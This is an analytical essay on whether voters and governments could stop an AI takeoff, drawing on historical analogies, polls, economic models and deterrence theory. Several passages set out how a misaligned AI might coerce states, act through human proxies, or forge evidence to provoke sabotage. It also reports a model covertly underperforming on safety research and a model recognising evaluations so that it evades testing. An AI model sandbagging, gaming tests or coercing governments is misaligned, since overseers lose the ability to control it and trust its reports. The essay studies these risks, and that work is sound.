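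Threats work better when the demand is clear, which is a problem for an AI that wants to stay hidden. If it explains what it wants, it reveals that it has aims of its own. If it just stops working, its customers may assume it is broken and switch to another model. It also has to convince the state that giving in will end the pressure. A government can sign an agreement to lift sanctions, but an AI's promise is harder to trust because its developer might retrain it.

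Sanctions succeeded 46 percent of the time when the two countries had been on good terms and 19 percent when they had been enemies. Of the nine successes against enemies, seven involved military force or the threat of it. An AI that states regarded as a rogue would therefore be poorly placed to coerce them. It would do better working through a human proxy with the legal standing it lacks. The AI could be the trusted product of a company that made the demands in its own name, or the adviser to a government that could impose sanctions for it.

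An AI has one advantage over a state, in that it has no voters who lose their jobs when trade stops. But its servers are in some country's territory and use that country's electricity, so it is open to more direct retaliation.

### The East India Company

Private companies have occasionally had great power over states. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared an AI that plays human factions off against each other to the British East India Company. The company received a royal charter in 1600 and won trading privileges from India's Mughal emperors. In the 1680s it went to war with the emperor Aurangzeb over its terms of trade. It lost, asked for his pardon and paid a fine of 150,000 rupees.

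Seventy years later the empire had largely broken up into regional states. In 1756 Siraj-ud-Daulah, the ruler of Bengal, seized the Company's settlement at Calcutta. The Company sent troops by sea from Madras, which he couldn't reach, and retook the town within months.

The East India Company then found allies inside Siraj's government. According to the National Army Museum, the head of a great Bengali banking family, the Jagat Seths, feared that Siraj would take its wealth. The bankers and Robert Clive, who commanded the Company's troops, secretly offered the throne to Mir Jafar, one of Siraj's commanders. Siraj had around 50,000 men at the battle of Plassey in June 1757, and Clive had about 3,000. Mir Jafar's troops mostly stood aside, and Clive won.

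In 1765 the East India Company gained the right to collect land revenue in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. World History Encyclopedia's *The Armies of the East India Company* notes that this money paid for an army to conquer more territory. Outlook India's *Seths Underwrote The Company Raj* reports that by the end of the century Bengal yielded the Company a surplus of 25 million rupees a year, while a leading rival, Mahadji Scindia, struggled to net 1.2 million from his lands in Malwa. According to the National Army Museum, by the early nineteenth century the Company had an army of 250,000 soldiers, the vast majority of them Indian.

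The East India Company went from trading in India to ruling there, but not through trade alone. It needed soldiers and a conspiracy to win Bengal, and then Bengal's taxes to keep growing. Aurangzeb's state was strong enough to discipline the Company. A weaker state could still seize its property, but this failed to stop the Company because it had bases and ships elsewhere. An AI with copies in several countries would have a similar advantage.

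Britain always had the power to rein in the East India Company, but took 85 years to do so fully. Parliament began to regulate the Company in 1773, when the Company needed a government loan. It later took away the Company's trading monopolies, and in 1858, after a major rebellion in India, it transferred the Company's territories to the Crown. None of these measures gave Indians a say in how fast their country changed.

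### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink is a satellite internet service run by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a cyberattack disabled another satellite network that Ukraine's forces used. A Ukrainian minister appealed to Musk on Twitter, and the first Starlink terminals arrived within days. Soldiers came to depend on them to fly drones and direct artillery.

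That dependence gave Elon Musk some control over military operations. In 2022 he refused a request to provide coverage near Crimea for an attack on Russia's fleet. In September that year SpaceX told the Pentagon it couldn't keep paying for the service indefinitely, and the Pentagon later signed a contract for it. Reuters reported in February 2025 that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting Ukraine off from the service while pressing it for a minerals deal. Musk denied the report.

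Ukraine couldn't seize SpaceX's satellites, and European alternatives had far fewer terminals. Ukraine could still use cables and radio for some purposes, and get allies to pay the bills, as Poland did for many of the terminals. The United States had much more power over SpaceX because it was a major customer and could regulate the company or order it to put military needs first. Musk's refusal prevented one operation but didn't make Ukraine stop fighting. That much influence might be enough for an AI that wanted one factory approved.

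### How dependent states are now

AI companies are growing very fast from a small base. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $17 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. That rate would bring in $68 billion a year, less than a tenth of a percent of world output. Even several companies of that size would be a small part of the economy.

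Computing power is much more concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Carvalho cites private investment in AI from 2013 to 2023 of $335 billion in the United States, $104 billion in China and $22 billion in Britain. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received roughly 60 percent of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the most advanced chips.

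A supplier's revenue is a poor guide to how badly people would miss it. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike, which then had annual revenue of about $3 billion, sent out a faulty update that crashed some 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. But most of the machines were working again within about a week, and an AI trying to coerce a government would need to sustain the damage for longer.

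The leading AI models also have fairly close substitutes. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculates that the best model anyone can download is about three months behind the best public ones. A country that lost access to an American model could run a downloaded one if it had enough chips. Carvalho accepts that if capable AI becomes cheap to run anywhere, firms will largely lose the power to coerce by denying service. He adds that governments might prevent this by restricting advanced models for security reasons, which would protect the leading firms from competition.

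### From 2 percent of output to half

Dependence could grow quickly if AI began to run whole industries. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, 2 of them in a sector that AI runs. That sector's output doubles every year, while the rest grows by 2 percent a year. After t years, the AI sector produces 2 × 2ᵗ units a year and the rest produces 98 × 1.02ᵗ. The two are equal when (2/1.02)ᵗ = 49, after about 5.8 years.

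The AI sector's share of output grows mostly in the later years. It is 13 percent after three years, 23 percent after four and 37 percent after five, and it passes half during the sixth. For most of that time, a voter could reasonably think that the old economy was still dominant.

Annual doubling is slower than Shulman expects. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, he argues that AI could direct human workers through phones and headsets as they convert the car industry to making robots. He thinks the industry, at its present scale, could then make a billion human-sized robots a year. He expects the stock of robots to double in under a year at first and later in months. If the AI sector in the example doubled every six months, it would pass half in less than three years.

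But a sector can double only if it has enough electricity and chips and is allowed to build. The next table shows the same economy under different limits.

| Limit on the AI sector | When it passes half of output |
|---|---|
| None | 5.8 years |
| A complete halt to growth for two years, starting after year 3 | 7.8 years |
| Chip supply holds growth to 50 percent a year from the start | 10.1 years |
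| Power shortages hold growth to 30 percent a year after year 3 | 10.7 years |
| Permits allow 10 more units of output each year after year 3 | 14.4 years |
| Permits allow 5 more units of output each year after year 3 | Never |

The two-year halt delays the AI sector's growth by only about two years, because the sector then resumes doubling. A fixed yearly allowance does much more because it replaces doubling with steady growth. With an allowance of 5 units a year, the sector's share peaks just below half after about 50 years, then slowly declines. A majority that wants to stay in control would therefore get more from a lasting cap on new capacity than from a short pause, as long as it could enforce the cap and other countries didn't race ahead.

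Economic leverage depends on how much people need what a sector produces and whether they can get it elsewhere, so AI could gain this leverage before or after it accounts for half of output. Farming makes up only about 1 percent of the American economy, yet Americans couldn't do without food for long. If AI makes a product very cheap, that product's share of output can fall even as people become more dependent on it. Conversely, a sector that makes luxuries in competing factories could be large without being able to threaten anyone.

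### Taxing, seizing and switching off

The usual reply is that governments make the rules inside their borders, so they can tax an AI company, take over its data centres or cut off its electricity. This reply is strong for a country that hosts the machines, because its government can collect more tax as the AI sector grows. Shulman points out that some governments already spend around half of national output. A government that kept spending the same share of a much larger economy would have plenty of money for backups, inspectors and soldiers.

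Taxation works less well for governments outside an AI company's home country. The company could register its intellectual property in a tax haven and charge its foreign subsidiaries so much for using it that they reported little profit. Carvalho expects governments to find such loopholes harder to close as the companies gain influence. A country could instead tax sales to its residents, but when Canada tried to tax technology companies' revenue, it gave way to pressure from their home government, the United States. An AI with the support of a powerful state could therefore get much more out of economic threats than it could alone.

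A government that seizes a business may be unable to run it. In September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant, which packaged many of its chips, and European carmakers warned that they might have to stop production. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. A seized data centre would at least contain usable chips, but the AI might erase itself first, and the country would still need software, spare parts and operators.

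A simpler response is to switch off the machines, which would stop the AI running on them from negotiating. But a government that relies on AI to run its hospitals, tax collection and power grid may hesitate because of the harm to its own country, even if it knows it is in danger. It can limit that harm by retaining staff who can do the essential work and by buying AI from several suppliers, preferably with different underlying models. These precautions look wasteful while the AI behaves well, so a finance ministry will be tempted to cut them.

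*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries. More governments would then have machines they could tax or shut down, and fewer would depend on a single foreign supplier. At present, a majority of Americans could in principle elect a government that turned off most of the world's largest AI data centres. A majority in Portugal could stop buying AI services from those data centres but could not shut them down.

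## Whether a majority could stop a takeoff in time

A majority of Americans would have the best chance of stopping a takeoff, and pollsters have asked them many times what they want.

### What people tell pollsters

Two of the most useful polls come from research centres that don't campaign on AI: Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Groups that want limits on AI have commissioned others, including the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) and a British poll for the non-profit Control AI, reported in Perrigo's *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (2025). The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) used online panels that people choose to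 join, so its sample is less reliable than a random one.

| Poll | Who answered | What they answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Control AI, January 2025 (Perrigo) | 2,344 British adults | Whether to outlaw "smarter-than-human" AI models | 60% in favour |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% never, or not until proven safe and controllable; 5% "as quickly as possible" |
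| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | Whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | Whether companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | Whether AI in the US is developing too fast, too slowly or about right | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

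In the Future of Life Institute's poll, "superhuman AI" meant systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to superintelligence as defined here. In the full results, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 30 percent thought nobody should ever develop it. Respondents had first read that proponents expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks, and that the step from expert-level to superhuman AI might take only weeks. That description may have alarmed some of them. But Pew and AP-NORC used plainer questions and also found that almost two thirds of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, so campaigners' wording doesn't fully explain the majority. YouGov (2026) found an even larger majority, 71 percent, in May.

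CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that wanting to slow AI development is different from wanting to stop it. About 67 percent of the Future of Life Institute's respondents called solving major scientific problems a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66 percent called possible human extinction a good reason not to.

Much less is known about opinion on superintelligence outside the United States and Britain. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries, with 28,333 respondents outside the United States, but it was about AI in daily life. Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant* notes that no more than 30 percent of adults in any country were more excited than concerned. China wasn't among the 25, but in a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI products did more good than harm,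 against 39 percent of Americans. Online samples in China lean towards educated city dwellers, so the true gap may be smaller. Even so, it would be rash to assume that most people in China want to go slowly.

### How firmly they hold these views

Americans' concern about AI has been steady for three years. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, the same as in the summer of 2023, with 51 and 50 percent in the two surveys in between. The figure had risen sharply before that, from 38 percent in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. Demand for regulation may still be growing. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 74 percent of adults thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, up from 69 percent a year before.

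Support for any particular measure is less firm and depends on how the question is asked. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's and no regulation, and the ban won by 63 percent to 17. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, the ban lost by 66 to 21. Support for keeping data centres out of the local area also fell, from 57 to 38 percent, when the alternative changed. The 82 percent in the table came from an agree-or-disagree question, which tends to exaggerate support because some people agree with almost any reasonable statement.

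These answers suggest that most American voters would accept continued development under rules they trusted. A company or an AI that wanted a takeoff could exploit this by offering safety standards that sounded strict but did not slow development.

Rivalry with other countries might also weaken the majority, though the evidence conflicts and comes from polls taken when no rival had actually pulled ahead. When forced to choose in a Center for Data Innovation (2024) poll, 43 percent of British adults preferred responsible development even if countries like China took the lead, and 39 percent preferred to stay at the frontier. A Fox News poll in December 2025 found that about eight in ten American voters favoured a careful approach and two in ten favoured speed to stay ahead of countries like China.

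The majority also lacks a party to represent it. In AP-NORC's poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly, but 39 percent of all adults trusted neither party to handle it well. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that data centres became prominent in major midterm races while President Trump resisted a slowdown for fear of China. A voter who cared a lot about the pace of AI might have found no candidate who agreed with them on it as well as on taxes, abortion and immigration.

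### Laws, chips and switches

A legislature could require companies to get a licence before a large training run, or before letting AI do most of their research. This would work best on companies with offices, bank accounts and executives who fear prison. It would do little to stop an AI that had already copied itself elsewhere, or a laboratory in a country with no such law.

Governments can also control the hardware. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare advanced chips to uranium, which states had to control to control nuclear weapons. They want governments to track the best chips by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and building in features that reveal a chip's location.

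A software intelligence explosion needs few new chips, so it could continue even if a country stopped every chip shipment. Export controls are therefore more useful against an industrial explosion, or against a rival that is still short of chips. To stop a software explosion, a government needs power over existing data centres.

Eighty-six percent of voters polled by the AI Policy Institute wanted an off switch. The institute describes three layers of control for such a switch. Governments can restrict access to specialised chips, a company can restrict a model's abilities or cut off its users, and as a last resort someone can disconnect a data centre's power and network. Cutting the power and network works without the AI's cooperation, but only on machines that people can find, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Disconnection also shuts down any hospital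 or bank that depends on those machines.

### Refusing to cooperate

A majority whose government won't act can stop cooperating with it. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a regime, end an occupation or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. They attribute much of the difference to the size of the campaigns. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 members, roughly four times as many as the average violent one, because people who would never pick up a gun will join a march or a strike. Soldiers and officials are also more likely to have relatives and neighbours in a larger campaign, which makes them less willing to carry out orders.

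A campaign to slow AI should be easier to win than one to bring down a government, because its aim would usually be more modest. But organisers may choose nonviolence where they already have a good chance, so their success may not be due to nonviolence alone. Nonviolent campaigns also succeed less often than they used to. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34 percent had succeeded since 2010, compared with about 8 percent of violent ones.

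Strikes work because rulers need what the strikers produce. Suppose a government will give in if it loses more than 20 percent of national output, and all workers are equally productive. If human workers are essential to 90 percent of output, a strike succeeds when about 22 percent of them join. If AI and robots take over enough work that people are essential to only 30 percent of output, about 67 percent of workers must join. Once that share of output falls below 20 percent, the strike fails even if every worker joins.

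Bahrain's government survived mass protests in 2011 without any AI. Early that year more than 100,000 people marched against it, in a country of about 1.2 million. Chenoweth had found that campaigns almost never failed once 3.5 percent of the population took part at their peak, but later listed Bahrain as an exception. The monarchy got most of its revenue from oil, which the protesters didn't produce. It had recruited many of its police and soldiers abroad, so they had few relatives in the crowd, and it brought in troops from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. A government with robot factories and robot police would depend on its people even less.

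A small group can still have great power if nobody can replace it quickly. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was chief executive again within five days. They wanted Altman back rather than slower AI, but the same threat could stop a training run. It would be weaker now than in 2023, because AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. Electricians and chip technicians may keep their leverage longer, at least until robots can do their jobs.

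### Threats between states

When a majority can't vote on a foreign AI project or strike against it, its government could threaten to wreck the project. Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI powers are already in a position to threaten each other this way. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return.

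Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, because that state might use the AI against them or lose control of it and endanger everybody. The rivals could start with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and, in the extreme, bomb the data centre. If every state expects this, none should make such a bid. To keep the threat from leading to war, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see what happens inside.

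MAIM could help a majority that wants to go slowly. In the earlier example, Arden and Borea needed outsiders who would punish a state for accepting the AI's offer, and MAIM gives those outsiders a reason to do so. It also doesn't require rivals to trust each other.

The proposal depends heavily on what governments believe. Mowshowitz points out in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that, for deterrence to work, a state has to be confident that at least one other major power takes superintelligence seriously. It must also expect that power to try to stop it from going ahead, and the attempt to either succeed or escalate to total war. A state that doubts any of this may go ahead. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly guessed that nobody would go far enough to prevent it, and a nuclear test is much easier to recognise than the last step before superintelligence.

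Two historical examples in *Superintelligence Strategy* support Mowshowitz's view more than they support MAIM. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials in the early 1960s seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack happened, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

Where states did attack, they mostly gained time. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then pursued a bomb in secret with more money and people. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009, and Iran replaced them within about a year. Mowshowitz isn't confident that sabotage would delay an AI project even by months. He expects it to get harder as AI takes over more of the work and checks for errors, and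 as developers learn to hide or scatter their computers.

The less a government gains by delaying a rival's project, the surer it must be of the threat before it attacks. Suppose the rival's success would do a state 100 units of harm, and sabotage has a 60 percent chance of working but would provoke retaliation that does 10 units of harm. If successful sabotage ended the project for good, it would be worth trying once the project had about a 17 percent chance of succeeding. If it only delayed the project and reduced the expected harm by 30 percent, that chance would have to be about 56 percent. By the time the evidence is that strong, the rival may already have a superintelligence.

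Threats could also start a war that nobody wants. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states can honestly disagree about which is ahead. One side might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. Both could fight expecting to win. Rendall and colleagues don't think China yet appears bent on racing to superintelligence, and they advise the United States not to provoke it into doing so.

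A misaligned AI could trick one government into destroying another's computers by forging evidence that the other was close to success, which would leave the AI's own host ahead. Nuclear strategists didn't face this problem. MAIM also offers no protection against an AI that already has copies in several countries, because there is no single project to sabotage.

A few leaders and their intelligence agencies would decide whether to attack, so voters would have little control. Voters might prefer a treaty. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest alone could lead states to adopt a moratorium on superintelligence as they come to see uncontrolled AI as more harmful. This is the case in which Arden and Borea both refuse to host the AI because each thinks hosting it would be worse than falling behind. The paper adds that growing concern among researchers and the public doesn't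 necessarily change policy, and the polls above support this.

### Law against the clock

How long a majority has to act depends on how far a software intelligence explosion could go. In the November 2026 debate that Patel hosted, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called this his main disagreement with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil doubts that such an explosion would last long enough to produce about ten years of progress in six months. He put the chance of that within three years at 10 to 20 percent, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027, and Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

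The European Union's AI Act shows how long a major law can take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later, while the act was still under negotiation, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the first draft had barely covered. The act entered into force in August 2024. Its bans on a few uses of AI applied from February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models from that August. The duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

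A comparable law begun today and completed at the same speed would enter into force in early 2030, after the period that Erdil's and Kokotajlo's percentages cover. If full automation instead arrived at Erdil's median date, a parliament would have time to complete about four such laws in succession.

Governments can also act much faster than this. The next table compares several responses with an intelligence explosion at the pace Erdil described, 20 times today's.

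| Response | Time it took | Progress in that time at 20 times today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff get Altman reinstated, 2023 | 5 days | About 3 months |
| Britain passes its Coronavirus Act, 2020 | 6 days | 4 months |
| The EU amends its AI Act, 2025–26 | 8 months | About 13 years |
| An average nonviolent campaign, in Chenoweth and Stephan's data | About 3 years | About 60 years |
| The EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 3 years 3 months | About 65 years |
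| The EU AI Act, from proposal to the first high-risk duties | 6 years 7 months | About 130 years |

An explosion is unlikely to keep up that pace for decades, so the last three rows show only that it would be over before the response arrived. The first two rows are more encouraging, but both describe responses to an emergency that everyone could see. Britain's Parliament also had a draft to work from, because officials had prepared for a flu pandemic.

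A majority could gain time by deciding in advance when to suspend AI research. American stock exchanges automatically halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent in a day, as happened four times in March 2020. A law could similarly suspend AI research inside a company once its models passed a certain threshold. The company would then have to argue for a restart, so delay would favour the majority. But a share index is public and its value is undisputed. A legislature would need an equally clear measure of how fast AI was improving, taken inside companies that have reasons to understate it.

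Voters who didn't act during the software explosion might get a second chance during the industrial explosion, which would take longer and be easier to see. By then, though, a superintelligence could be ready to oppose them.

### Whether anyone would notice

Most people can't judge how capable AI is from the products they use. In a YouGov poll that ended on June 1, 2026, 43 percent of Americans said AI was worse than humans at thinking and reasoning, 21 percent said it was about the same, and 17 percent said it was better. A company could also keep its best model to itself while it automated its research, and then even outside experts would see only older models.

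The public would therefore depend on people and monitoring software inside the company. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the company's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the work was for safety and about 16 percent when it was for making AI more capable. OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed this, although staff had seen the model abandon solutions that worked. The results show that a model can hold back on work meant to keep AI under control, and that today's monitors may not catch it. They aren't evidence of a plot, because the behaviour went along with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors.

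Tests before release have a different weakness, because a deceptive model could behave well whenever it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. A model may behave the same whether or not it notices a test. But suppose a deceptive model behaves perfectly when it suspects a test and misbehaves 10 percent of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects 96 of 100 tests, only four can expose it, and it has a 66 percent chance of passing them all. If it suspected none, its chance of passing all 100 would be about 0.003 percent.

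Other signs are harder to hide. A company that ran millions of AI researchers would use a lot of electricity, and its human staff would notice that they had little left to do. Whistleblowers may be the public's best source of information. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, about 70 percent of Republicans and 68 percent of Democrats wanted legal protection for them. But a whistleblower still has to persuade a public that has heard many warnings about AI and seen most of them pass without a disaster.

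### The politics of slowing down in late 2026

In October 2025 a group that included Prince Harry, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and former national security officials called for a prohibition on superintelligence. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, the signatories wanted it to last until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". This is one of the few proposals that would give a majority an explicit veto.

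More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a different letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down. Because they work at the companies whose research would have to slow, they could also refuse to continue it.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Amodei proposed legislation that would require frontier companies to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could also block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days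 before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

The wait could greatly slow an intelligence explosion. If an automated laboratory could build a much stronger model every 30 days, it would produce about twelve generations a year. With the wait, each generation would take 90 to 120 days, so it would produce only three or four. Each wait would also give a legislature enough time to pass an emergency law, though not one like the AI Act. Someone would have to decide what counts as "much stronger", and a company could try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements instead.

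Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which means an industry shaping its own regulation for its own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford inspectors and paperwork more easily than a new competitor can. But the wait would most restrict the companies with the strongest models, and nearly two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, a concern that doesn't depend on what Amodei stands to gain. The charge is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the details.

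Washington's reluctance leaves room for other governments. On November 30, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, both belong to the G20, so the compact could include them.

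However, a G20 agreement has no legal force by itself, and each country would still have to pass laws to carry it out. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill. In January 2025, 60 percent of British adults wanted to outlaw smarter-than-human AI. Nearly two years later, they are waiting for a summit due in the same year that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence.
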